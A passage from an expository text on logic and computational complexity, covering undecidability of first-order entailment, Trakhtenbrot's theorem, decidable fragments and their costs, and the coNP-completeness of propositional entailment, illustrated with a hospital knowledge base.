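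Börger and colleagues give an example in which showing that a query is not entailed would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have constructed a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution if and only if the hypothesis is false. A finite set of arithmetical axioms, known as Q, entails that such a solution exists if and only if one does. With Q as the KB and "the equation has a solution" as the query, a search for a proof of the query eventually halts if the hypothesis is false, and the proof it finds refutes the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the search runs forever and never establishes that the hypothesis is true.

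### Why searching for countermodels does not help

A proof is a certificate for "yes", a finite object that a program can use to check the answer. If every "no" also had such a certificate, a program could confirm every "no" by listing all possible certificates and checking them one by one. The theorem rules out such a program, so countermodels cannot always serve as certificates for "no", though they seem natural candidates.

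A program can search through the finite interpretations. For each size of domain, a finite vocabulary has only finitely many interpretations (apart from renaming the objects), and the program can evaluate every sentence in each of them. This search sometimes succeeds even when the obvious countermodel is infinite. For example, the two-instruction machine above never halts, but its KB has a countermodel with two objects, 0 and 1. In this countermodel, s maps both objects to 1, S0 holds of (0, 0) and (1, 0), S1 holds only of (1, 0), and S2 holds of nothing.

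Other KBs have no finite models at all. Suppose that someone writes three sentences about ancestry:

- ∀x ¬DescendsFrom(x, x)
- ∀x∀y∀z (DescendsFrom(x, y) ∧ DescendsFrom(y, z) → DescendsFrom(x, z))
- ∀x∃y DescendsFrom(x, y)

The natural numbers satisfy these sentences if DescendsFrom(x, y) means that x is less than y. No finite domain can satisfy them. Every object descends from some object, so we can build an endless chain in which each object descends from the next. In a finite domain, this chain must repeat an object. By the second sentence, that object descends from itself, which contradicts the first sentence.

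The query ∃x∀y ¬DescendsFrom(y, x) means that there is somebody from whom nobody descends. It is true in the natural numbers, where 0 is such an object, and false in the integers, where every number has a smaller one, so the KB entails neither the query nor its negation. A program that searches for a proof of either one, or a finite countermodel to either one, will run forever. A KB author might plausibly write each of the KB's three sentences with only a few hundred people in mind.

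A more ambitious program could also search for infinite countermodels that have finite descriptions, such as programs that compute their functions and predicates. This would handle the ancestry example but cannot work in general, because some satisfiable KBs have no model whose functions and predicates can all be computed by programs. Börger and colleagues construct such a KB from a two-register machine, using only simple rules between pairs of atoms and two facts about the machine's halting states.

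### When only finite domains count

Levesque and Brachman observed that knowledge representation usually deals with finite domains, so a designer might decide to ignore infinite interpretations. A KB would then entail α if α is true in every *finite* interpretation that makes the KB true. A search for finite countermodels would eventually recognise every sentence that is not entailed, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can recognise every sentence that is entailed under this definition.

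The proof again uses machines. For each two-register machine, we write a sentence that is true in some finite interpretation exactly when the machine halts. Its objects form a line with a first member, and they serve both as moments in time and as register contents. The sentence requires that:

- at the first moment, the machine is at instruction 0 with both registers at 0;
- if the machine is at any instruction other than the halting one, there is a next moment, at which the machine is in the situation that the instruction produces.

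If the machine halts after k steps, the numbers from 0 to k are enough objects for a model, since neither register can exceed k. If it never halts, every moment requires a later one, so the sentence has no finite model and, over finite domains, entails a contradiction. A procedure that confirmed every entailment over finite domains would therefore recognise every machine that never halts. Since we can recognise the machines that halt by running them, the halting problem would be decidable.

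| | All domains | Finite domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program confirm every "yes"? | yes, by searching for proofs | no |
| Can a program confirm every "no"? | no | yes, by searching for finite countermodels |

Therefore, no proof system is both sound and complete for finite domains, since a search for its proofs would confirm every entailment that holds over them, which no procedure can do. If an author can state the maximum number of objects, a program can test entailment by checking every interpretation up to that size, which it cannot do if the author knows only that the number is finite.

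Trakhtenbrot's theorem also limits what algorithms can do for ordinary entailment. A program that searches for proofs and finite countermodels at the same time fails to halt only when a sentence has countermodels but all of them are infinite. Börger and colleagues prove that every algorithm that always halts gives wrong answers for some sentences that have a proof or a finite countermodel, even if any answer is accepted for the remaining sentences.

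### How little of the logic is needed

The machine KBs use only a small part of first-order logic, with no negation or disjunction, and each of their rules derives one atom from one other atom. These are Horn rules, which derive an atom from one or more atoms and are the basis of the programming language Prolog. Börger and colleagues point out that even Prolog programs this restricted, with two-place predicates and at most one premise per rule, can compute every computable function. Entailment here is undecidable because the function symbol s lets a few rules generate infinitely many terms, not because of the reasoning by cases that showed that Ben wears a wristband.

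Banning function symbols does not remove the difficulty if authors can still write ∃ after ∀, because "every x has a successor" can do the same work. Logicians have mapped this territory by moving all of a sentence's quantifiers to the front and classifying sentences by the resulting pattern, or prefix. In 1962 Kahr, Moore and Wang proved that satisfiability is undecidable for sentences with the prefix ∀∃∀, even without function symbols or equality. Ordinary statements can have this prefix. One example is "every employee has a supervisor who can open every door that the employee can open":

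∀x∃u∀y (Supervises(u, x) ∧ (Opens(x, y) → Opens(u, y))).

Börger and colleagues prove the result with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles with coloured edges can cover a quarter of the plane, extending without end upwards and to the right, so that touching edges have the same colour. There are finitely many types of tile and an unlimited number of each type, and the tiles may not be rotated. Robert Berger proved that no algorithm solves this puzzle for every finite set of tile types.

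To express the puzzle in logic, we introduce a predicate for each type of tile, which holds of (x, y) when a tile of that type lies in column x and row y. The sentence begins ∀x∃u∀y, where u plays the part of x + 1, and its body has three requirements:

- the position (x, y) does not have tiles of two types;
- the tiles at (x, y) and (u, y), which are side by side, match;
- the tiles at (y, x) and (y, u), which are one above the other, match.

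Since ∃u comes before ∀y, the choice of u depends only on x, so the same u works in every row. With the coordinates exchanged, the same u also works in every column. Any tiling yields a model of the sentence. Conversely, given any model, we can start from one object, repeatedly choose a suitable u, and read off a tiling. The sentence is therefore satisfiable exactly when the tiles can cover the quarter-plane.

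The only other minimal pattern of this kind is ∀∀∀∃. Without function symbols or equality, satisfiability is decidable for every prefix that contains neither pattern, either consecutively or with other quantifiers in between. Restricting the vocabulary instead helps little. László Kalmár showed in 1936 that a single two-place predicate is enough for undecidability if the quantifiers are unrestricted. Yuri Gurevich showed in 1976 that a single universal quantifier is enough if the language has equality and two one-place function symbols.

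### How the result differs from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

"Complete" has a different meaning in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 than in his completeness theorem. In the completeness theorem, a proof procedure is complete if it derives everything that a KB entails. In the incompleteness theorem, a theory, which is a possibly infinite set of sentences, is complete if it entails either α or ¬α for every sentence α of its language. The incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory is complete if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

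The hospital KB is also incomplete in this sense, since its five sentences do not settle whether Ben is allergic to aspirin. That is unsurprising in such a small KB, but Gödel's theorem is remarkable because it applies to theories that mathematicians hoped would settle every question in arithmetic. His theorem is about what a theory leaves open, whereas the theorem of Church and Turing is about whether an algorithm can tell which sentences follow. Turing noted that his result was "quite different" from Gödel's.

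He also explained why a theory is decidable if it is consistent and complete and a program can list its axioms. To decide whether the theory entails α, a program can list the theory's proofs until one ends in α or ¬α, which completeness guarantees will happen. The theory entails α if that proof ends in α, and does not if it ends in ¬α, because a consistent theory cannot entail both.

One example is the theory of a linear ordering with no first or last member and with another member between any two. A few sentences axiomatise it and it is complete, so a program can decide every query. All its models are infinite, like those of the ancestry KB, so having only infinite models does not by itself make inference undecidable.

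A decidable theory can be incomplete. For example, in propositional logic, a KB containing only p entails neither q nor ¬q, and a truth table shows this.

Turing's argument also works in reverse. If a consistent theory is undecidable and a program can list its axioms, the theory must be incomplete. Börger and colleagues show that their KB without computable models remains undecidable under every consistent extension. An author therefore cannot make this KB settle every query by adding sentences that a program can list, unless the additions introduce a contradiction. The proof of the completeness theorem extends any consistent KB to a consistent set of sentences that settles every query, but no program can list such a set for this KB.

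## Why a decidable problem may still take too long to solve

Some queries in full first-order logic have only infinite countermodels, and a double search that looks for proofs and finite countermodels at once never ends on them. A fragment of the logic, which allows only certain kinds of sentence, may contain no such queries. A fragment has the finite model property if every satisfiable sentence in it is true in some interpretation with a finite domain. If a KB and a negated query both belong to a fragment with this property, the query has a finite countermodel whenever the KB does not entail it, so the double search always ends and entailment is decidable.

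*Math 260A* (Aisenberg, 2012) describes the search for a language whose only predicate is equality. To test whether a sentence is valid, the program works in stages. At stage i, it evaluates the sentence in a domain of i objects and returns no if the sentence is false there. Otherwise, it lists all proofs of fewer than i symbols and returns yes if one of them proves the sentence. The sentence "If there are at least three objects, there are at least four" is false in a domain of exactly three, so the program returns no by stage 3.

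The argument shows that the program stops, but it gives no useful limit on the running time. When the language has predicates, each stage must cover every interpretation of a given size, and a single two-place predicate has 2¹⁰⁰ interpretations over ten objects, or about 10³⁰. To estimate the running time, logicians calculate how large the smallest countermodel can be for a KB and query of a given length. A program with this limit can check every interpretation up to that size and answer yes if none is a countermodel, so it no longer needs to search for proofs. But for most of the fragments below, the limit is at least exponential in that length.

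### Measuring running time

The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n, expressed as a function of n. The next table compares three such functions. The times in brackets assume a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 (10 microseconds) |
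| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 (1 millisecond) |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (13 days) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |

Faster hardware helps exponential-time algorithms far less than polynomial-time ones. If an algorithm takes n³ steps on an input of length n, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time. If the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, the inputs can be only about ten symbols longer.

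Complexity theorists group decision problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the following table, p(n) stands for any polynomial, such as n³ + 5n.

| Class | Condition for a problem to belong |
|---|---|
| P | Some algorithm solves it in p(n) steps. |
| NP | Every yes has a certificate that a program can check in p(n) steps. |
| coNP | Every no has a certificate that a program can check in p(n) steps. |
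| PSPACE | Some algorithm solves it with p(n) cells of memory, however long it takes. |
| EXPTIME | Some algorithm solves it in 2^p(n) steps. |
| NEXPTIME | Every yes has a certificate that a program can check in 2^p(n) steps. |
| 2EXPTIME | Some algorithm solves it in 2^(2^p(n)) steps. |

P is contained in both NP and coNP. Those two classes are contained in PSPACE because a program can try all the short certificates one after another in the same memory. PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME because p(n) cells of memory have only exponentially many possible contents, and a program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever. EXPTIME is contained in NEXPTIME, which is contained in 2EXPTIME.

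Results about fragments usually concern satisfiability, but they also apply to entailment because a KB entails α exactly when the KB together with ¬α is unsatisfiable. If satisfiability is in NP or NEXPTIME, entailment is in coNP or coNEXPTIME, respectively. PSPACE, EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME stay the same, because a deterministic algorithm that always halts can reverse its answer.

Theorists use reductions to compare two problems. A reduction from X to Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. The translation of two-register machines into KBs is an example. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

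### Polynomial time as the definition of "tractable"

In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed polynomial time as the criterion for whether a computer can feasibly solve a problem. This became known as the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) collect the arguments for the thesis and point out that neither man insisted on it.

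One argument for equating tractability with P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is that P does not depend on the choice of machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can recognise a palindrome of length n in time proportional to n, whereas a machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps. The choice of machine can therefore affect whether a problem is solvable in linear time, but not whether it is solvable in polynomial time, because each of the standard models can simulate the others with at most a polynomial slowdown.

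Defining feasible as polynomial time also has the advantage that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. If a program calls an n² algorithm at each of its own n² steps, it takes about n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial. If feasible meant at most n² steps, both parts would be feasible but the whole program would not.

The remaining argument is that, in practice, brute-force search solves many problems in exponential time, but finding any polynomial algorithm usually takes a new mathematical idea, after which improvements come more easily. For example, Edmonds wanted to pair off as many linked points in a network as possible. His algorithm took on the order of V²E steps for V points and E links, and later authors reduced this to VE and then to √V·E.

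The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the main objections to equating tractability with polynomial time. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n, runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. An algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps runs in exponential time, yet it takes fewer steps than an n² algorithm on inputs of up to about 50 million symbols. Worst-case time can also mislead when the hard inputs are rare in practice.

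Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow on a very large input. On a KB of a billion facts, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10¹⁸ of them, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second. Even one pass through the facts takes a second, which is too long for a service that answers thousands of queries per second. Ladha and colleagues mention that specialists in the field of property testing treat reading the whole input as infeasible.

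Defenders reply that extreme polynomials hardly ever arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, very few problems known to be in P have resisted attempts to find an algorithm with an exponent below 7 and a constant factor below 1,000. Problems that require n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps exist, but theorists construct them deliberately. Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that this reply is empirical. It makes membership in P a good reason to look for a fast program, though a designer with a billion facts still has to check the exponent. The reply also doesn't address tiny constants in an exponential, such as the 0.000001 above. Most lower bounds in logic leave such constants unspecified, so they do not by themselves show that inputs of ordinary length are hard.

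### Proved and conjectured intractability

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with more time can solve more problems. According to their time hierarchy theorem, for time limits t₁ and t₂ of the kind that arise in practice, if t₁(n)·log t₁(n) becomes negligible compared with t₂(n) as the input length n grows, some problem can be solved within t₂ but not within t₁.

The proof adds a time limit to the diagonal argument for the halting problem. A program D takes the text of a program p, of length n, and runs p on that text. D counts its own steps and stops at t₂(n). If p has produced an answer by then, D outputs the opposite answer, and otherwise D outputs no. Suppose that some program q solves the same problem as D within the limit t₁. When D receives the text of q, it has time to finish the simulation, since the logarithm allows for the extra steps needed to run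 one program inside another. (If the text is too short for t₂ to be much larger than t₁, we can lengthen it with comments.) D then outputs the opposite of q's answer, which contradicts the assumption that q solves the same problem.

Taking 2ⁿ and 2²ⁿ as the two time limits shows that P is smaller than EXPTIME. So no EXPTIME-hard problem is in P, because otherwise we could solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time by reducing it to that one. EXPTIME-hard problems are therefore provably intractable, and so are NEXPTIME-hard and 2EXPTIME-hard ones.

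Problems of this kind can arise naturally. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes how Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer looked for natural examples once it became clear how hard the P versus NP question was. In 1972 they found that deciding whether a text pattern written with a squaring operation matches every string takes exponential memory. In 1984 J. M. Robson showed that deciding who wins a game of checkers is EXPTIME-complete when the board can have any size. This result does not apply to the usual 8 × 8 board, because a finite table can hold the answer for every position.

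For NP-complete, coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, intractability is still a conjecture. The hierarchy theorem shows that at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME is strictly larger than the one before it, but not which one. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the possibility that AI will find a proof.

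Unproven beliefs about hardness can be wrong. Many researchers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a restricted form of propositional satisfiability, requires exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity reported. The proof did not provide a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, so P versus NP remains open. Every hardness result that relied on the hypothesis lost its support, but results derived from the hierarchy theorem were unaffected.

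### The cost of decidable fragments

Monadic logic allows only one-place predicates and, in the version considered here, no equality. *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets* (Meyer, 1975) shows how a short monadic sentence can require an enormous domain. Suppose a hospital uses 30 predicates to record 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and a sentence states that for every patient and each of the 30 facts, there is a patient who differs from the first in only that fact. Starting from any patient, we can reach every combination of facts by changing one fact at a time, so the sentence is true only in domains with at least 2³⁰ objects, more than a billion, although it has fewer than 2,000 connectives.

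Every satisfiable monadic sentence with n predicates and no equality has a model with at most 2ⁿ objects. Two objects that satisfy the same predicates are interchangeable, so we can merge them without changing the truth of any sentence. A list of the combinations of predicates that occur in the model is a certificate of at most exponential length, which places satisfiability in NEXPTIME. The problem is also NEXPTIME-hard. Meyer reports a lower bound of 2^(ε·L/log L) steps, for some constant ε above 0 and infinitely many sentences, where L is the length of the sentence. The bound holds even for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a certificate.

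Sentences in the Bernays-Schönfinkel fragment have no function symbols and can be written with all quantifiers at the front, every ∃ before every ∀. Four of the five hospital sentences belong to the fragment. The fifth, "everyone's doctor treats them", does not because it uses the function doctorOf. Skolemization introduces only constants in this fragment, so the Herbrand universe is finite. A program can therefore write out all the ground instances and treat the result as a propositional problem.

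The difficulty is the number of instances. A rule that mentions a patient, two drugs, a ward, a doctor and a nurse has six variables. With 100 constants, each variable has 100 possible values, so the rule has 100⁶ = 10¹² ground instances. A program that wrote a billion of them per second would need 17 minutes for this rule and more than 3,000 years for a rule with ten variables.

If the rules are fixed and only the number of constants grows, the number of rule instances grows polynomially. The exponent is the number of variables in a rule, so the number of instances can grow exponentially when the rules are part of the input. Harry Lewis proved in 1980 that satisfiability for this fragment is NEXPTIME-complete. If the designer sets a fixed limit on the number of variables per rule, grounding produces a propositional problem of polynomial size, and satisfiability is in NP.

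Two-variable logic limits each sentence to the variables x and y but lets authors use them again. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026), in *The Triguarded Fragment*, give a geographical example, according to which every Baltic state borders a Baltic state that does not border Poland:

∀x (BalticState(x) → ∃y (Borders(x, y) ∧ BalticState(y) ∧ ∀x (Borders(y, x) → x ≠ poland))).

The inner ∀x reuses x for the neighbours of y, so two variables are enough to describe a chain of three places. Dana Scott proved the two-variable fragment without equality decidable in 1962, and Michael Mortimer extended the result to include equality in 1975. Every satisfiable sentence in the fragment has a model of at most exponential size, and satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. Meyer's sentence about patients uses only two variables, so it shows that exponential size can be necessary in this fragment too.

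The guarded fragment allows any number of variables but restricts the quantifiers. Each quantified formula must include an atomic formula, its guard, that contains all the free variables of the guarded formula. In ∀x∀y (Allergic(x, y) → Wristband(x)), the guard is Allergic(x, y). The sentence "every country either borders or is detached from every sea" has no guard, because no single atom in its condition relates the country to the sea. Satisfiability in the fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, or EXPTIME-complete if the designer limits the number of arguments a predicate can take. Many description logics, which are languages for defining classes, translate into this fragment with predicates of at most two arguments.

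The rule that a descendant's descendants are also descendants made all models of the ancestry KB infinite. Neither fragment can express this rule. Its usual formulation uses three variables, and no atom in it contains all three.

Kieroński and colleagues combine the two fragments by requiring guards only for formulas with three or more free variables. The resulting triguarded fragment also has the finite model property, but with limited use of equality its satisfiability problem is N2EXPTIME-complete. N2EXPTIME is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that a program can check in doubly exponential time. With unrestricted equality the triguarded fragment is undecidable, even though both original fragments remain decidable with equality.

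| Fragment | Smallest model of a satisfiable sentence | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Monadic | at most exponential | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Bernays-Schönfinkel | no larger than the number of constants after Skolemization | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two-variable | at most exponential | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Guarded | at most doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Triguarded | at most doubly exponential | N2EXPTIME-complete |

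Searching for a model can take a long time even when the domain is small. Bernays-Schönfinkel models have few objects, but a predicate with k arguments can hold or fail for every sequence of k objects, so describing one model can take exponential space. Every problem in the table is NEXPTIME-hard, so all of them would remain intractable even if P equaled NP.

Some applications need an ordering, for example to record which event came first. Two-variable logic cannot express that an order is transitive, so logicians build the order into the language. *Two Variables and Two-Dimensional Structures* (2026) settles three open cases over finite domains. Satisfiability for two-variable logic with one linear order and one successor relation is still NEXPTIME-complete. With two linear orders, it is EXPSPACE-hard, which matches an upper bound known since 2010. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable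 with exponential memory. With two linear orders and the successor of one of them, satisfiability is also in EXPSPACE.

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) uses the same methods to classify fragments of English by how hard it is to decide whether a set of sentences can all be true. This problem is NP-complete for a fragment whose sentences translate into logic with one variable, EXPTIME-complete for a fragment that also uses two-place predicates, and NEXPTIME-complete for one that translates into two-variable logic.

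### A lower bound for sentences of 610 symbols

All these lower bounds describe what happens as sentences grow without limit, so they may not matter to an author who needs only short sentences. Stockmeyer and Meyer answered this objection for one decidable logic in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. The proof first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, and the journal version followed in 2002.

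WS1S, the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor, is a logic whose sentences are about the natural numbers. A first-order variable stands for a number, a second-order variable stands for a finite set of numbers, and the basic statements are y = x + 1 and x ∈ S. J. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot proved around 1960 that a program can decide which sentences are true. But in 1972 Meyer proved that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time such a program needs.

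Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any Boolean circuit that correctly decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Even if the gates were no bigger than protons, the circuit would be too large for the known universe. They measured circuit size instead of counting a Turing machine's steps because, for sentences of limited length, a machine could store every answer in a huge table and look each one up quickly.

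The proof has three steps:

1. *Some function needs a huge circuit.* Consider functions that take 430 bits and return one bit. There are 2^(2⁴³⁰) of them. There are fewer circuits with 2⁴²⁰ gates of a single standard type, so some function has no such circuit. Put the functions in alphabetical order by their tables of values, and let f be the first one without such a circuit.
2. *A short sentence can describe that function.* A formula of fewer than 400 symbols expresses "a circuit with 2⁴²⁰ gates computes the function F", with finite sets of numbers standing for functions, circuits and computations. Using this formula, the authors write, for each input x, a sentence of 610 symbols that is true exactly when f(x) = 1.
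3. *A small circuit for the logic would compute the function cheaply.* Suppose that a circuit C decides all sentences of 610 symbols. To compute f(x), we can convert x into its sentence, which takes relatively few gates, and feed the sentence to C. The two circuits together compute f, so they must be enormous. Since the converter is small, C must be enormous.

Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen. In the proof, a short sentence describes a function that no small circuit can compute. Random choices barely help, since a circuit that may use random bits and only has to be right with probability 2/3 still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols.

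The theorem shows that every smaller circuit gets at least one sentence wrong, but not that typical sentences are hard. The paper could raise that number only to about 10¹²¹ sentences, which it describes as an insignificant fraction of those with 610 symbols. It was still an open question at publication whether any fixed fraction of the sentences must be hard.

### Arithmetic with addition

Presburger arithmetic is the first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition but not multiplication. One of its true sentences is ∀x∃y (x = y + y ∨ x = y + y + 1), which says that every number is even or odd. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide whether each sentence in this language is true, whereas adding multiplication makes the theory undecidable.

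In *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved that every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for a fixed constant c above 0 and all sufficiently large n. Derek Oppen and others soon found that a triply exponential number of steps is enough to decide any sentence. Fischer and Rabin's lower bound for addition on the real numbers has only one exponential.

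The lower bounds on the time needed to decide Presburger arithmetic also apply to the length of its proofs. For any set of axioms that yields every true sentence of the theory and that a program can easily recognise, some true sentences have no proof shorter than doubly exponential in the length of the sentence. In full first-order logic, no computable function of a formula's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Presburger arithmetic has such a limit, but a proof can still be too long to write down, even if we know the right step to take each time.

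Meyer concluded that decidability is not even evidence that a practical procedure exists, because nearly all the decidable theories known to logicians required exponential time or more. The notable exception was propositional logic, which nobody has yet proved to require more than polynomial time.

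## The complexity of inference in propositional logic

An interpretation in propositional logic assigns true or false to each letter. A KB with n letters therefore has 2ⁿ interpretations, and a program can decide entailment by checking them all. In the part of the hospital KB that concerns Ben, p stands for "Ben is allergic to penicillin", q for "Ben is allergic to aspirin" and r for "Ben wears a red wristband". This part consists of p ∨ q, p → r and q → r, and its truth table has eight rows.

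| p | q | r | p ∨ q | p → r | q → r | Whole KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | true | true | false |
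| false | false | false | false | true | true | false |

The KB is true in three rows, and r is true in all of them, so the KB entails r. It does not entail q, because the third row makes the KB true and q false.

Each additional propositional letter doubles the number of rows in a truth table. With 50 letters there are 2⁵⁰ rows, and a program that checks a billion rows per second would take 13 days to check them all. A hospital that records three yes-or-no facts about each of 100 patients needs 300 letters, which give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. The same program would take more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

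### Satisfiability is NP-complete

Nobody knows whether some other method decides every propositional query in polynomial time. Such a method exists if and only if P = NP. This follows from the Cook-Levin theorem, which states that propositional satisfiability (SAT) is NP-complete. Stephen Cook proved the theorem in 1971, and Leonid Levin published it independently in 1973.

SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a short certificate. It remains to show that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. Take any such problem, an input x, and a Turing machine that checks certificates for the problem within T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of x. The machine's tape extends to the right from square 0, so in T steps its head cannot get past square T. The reduction describes the machine's run with three kinds of letter:

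- C(t, i, a): at step t, square i contains symbol a.
- H(t, i): at step t, the head is on square i.
- Q(t, s): at step t, the machine is in state s.

These look like atoms of first-order logic, but each one is a single propositional letter. The formula joins four requirements by ∧:

1. *Start.* At step 0 the head is on square 0, the machine is in its starting state and the tape contains x. The squares reserved for the certificate may each contain 0 or 1.
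2. *Consistency.* At every step, each square contains exactly one symbol, the head is on exactly one square and the machine is in exactly one state.
3. *Moves.* Each step follows from the one before by the machine's rules.
4. *Acceptance.* At step T the machine is in its accepting state.

Suppose that one of the machine's rules is "in state s, reading 1, write 0, move right and enter state u". For step 7 and square 3, the formula includes

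H(7, 3) ∧ Q(7, s) ∧ C(7, 3, 1) → C(8, 3, 0) ∧ H(8, 4) ∧ Q(8, u).

It includes a similar sentence for every other step and square, along with sentences stating that a square keeps its symbol when the head is elsewhere.

If the machine accepts some certificate, its run gives each letter a truth value, and these values satisfy the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment describes an accepting run, and we can read the certificate off the tape at step 0. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the answer for x is yes. The formula's length is polynomial in the length of x, but a check that takes 1,000 steps on a machine with three symbols and ten states already gives a formula with about four million letters.

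The KBs that described two-register machines used ∀ to cover every step at once, so their size did not depend on how long the machine ran. Propositional logic has no quantifiers, so the formula has to describe each step separately. The formula can therefore only describe a run with a known time limit, which is why the construction proves NP-hardness and not undecidability.

The theorem still holds if every formula is a conjunction of clauses with at most three literals, a problem known as 3-SAT. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the standard conversion, due to Grigori Tseitin, which introduces a new letter for each part of a long clause. For example, to shorten p ∨ q ∨ r ∨ s, we let z stand for p ∨ q and write

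(¬p ∨ z) ∧ (¬q ∨ z) ∧ (p ∨ q ∨ ¬z) ∧ (z ∨ r ∨ s).

The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, and it is longer by only a constant factor. Satisfiability is in P when each clause has at most two literals.

### Entailment is coNP-complete

People often describe propositional inference as NP-complete. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but entailment is coNP-complete, and its short certificates belong to the answer no.

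A formula φ is satisfiable exactly when the KB {φ} does not entail a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p. No interpretation makes p ∧ ¬p true, so any interpretation that satisfies φ is a countermodel. Take the following formula as φ:

(p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q).

The formula φ is true when p and q are both true, so {φ} does not entail p ∧ ¬p. Adding the clause ¬p ∨ ¬q rules out that assignment, and each of the other three assignments already makes one of the original clauses false. The enlarged KB is therefore unsatisfiable and entails every formula, including p ∧ ¬p.

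This equivalence also yields a proof that entailment is coNP-complete. Entailment is in coNP because a countermodel is a short certificate that an entailment fails. To show that it is coNP-hard, let X be any problem in coNP. Swapping X's yes and no answers gives a problem in NP, so the Cook-Levin reduction turns each input of X into a formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when X's answer is no. Therefore {φ} entails p ∧ ¬p exactly when X's answer is yes. Entailment remains coNP-hard when queries are limited to single letters, because {φ} entails a letter that does not occur in φ only if φ is unsatisfiable.

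The confusion may go back to Cook's 1971 paper, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, which compared problems by a looser kind of reduction. This reduction allows a program to call a solver for the other problem and reverse its answer, so satisfiability and entailment are equally hard under it.

The distinction between NP-completeness and coNP-completeness hardly matters for running time, since a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for entailment, and vice versa. It does matter for certificates, because if entailment were NP-complete, every entailed query would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists doubt it.

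### Which answers have short certificates

In propositional logic, queries that are not entailed always have short certificates, whereas in first-order logic the queries that always have certificates are the entailed ones.

| | First-order logic | Propositional logic |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for "entailed" | a finite proof, but no computable function limits its length | a proof, but nobody knows a system in which it is always short |
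| Certificate for "not entailed" | sometimes none | a truth assignment, with one bit per letter |

The difference comes from the countermodels. A first-order countermodel may be infinite and may have no finite description that a program can use, whereas a propositional countermodel is one row of a truth table. To show that no row is a countermodel, we must somehow account for all 2ⁿ rows. The complete truth table does this and is therefore a proof, but its length is exponential in n.

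In first-order logic, "unknown" is the one answer from the Ask operation that no program can confirm in every case, but in propositional logic it always has a short certificate. The certificate consists of two assignments that satisfy the KB, one making the query true and the other making it false. A nurse who doubts the answer "unknown" about Ben's aspirin allergy can check both assignments by hand.

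If both the yes and no answers to a problem always have finite certificates, the problem is decidable. It may still be intractable even if those certificates are always short, because there are exponentially many candidates to search through.

### Short proofs and the question of NP versus coNP

Cook and Robert Reckhow studied whether any proof system could give every valid formula a short proof. Their 1979 paper founded the field of proof complexity, according to *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026). They defined a proof system as any polynomial-time program that takes a formula and a text, accepts at least one text for every valid formula, and accepts none for any other formula. Truth tables, resolution, and the axioms and rules in logic textbooks all fit this definition. It also covers proofs of entailment, since entailment from a KB amounts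 to the validity of an implication.

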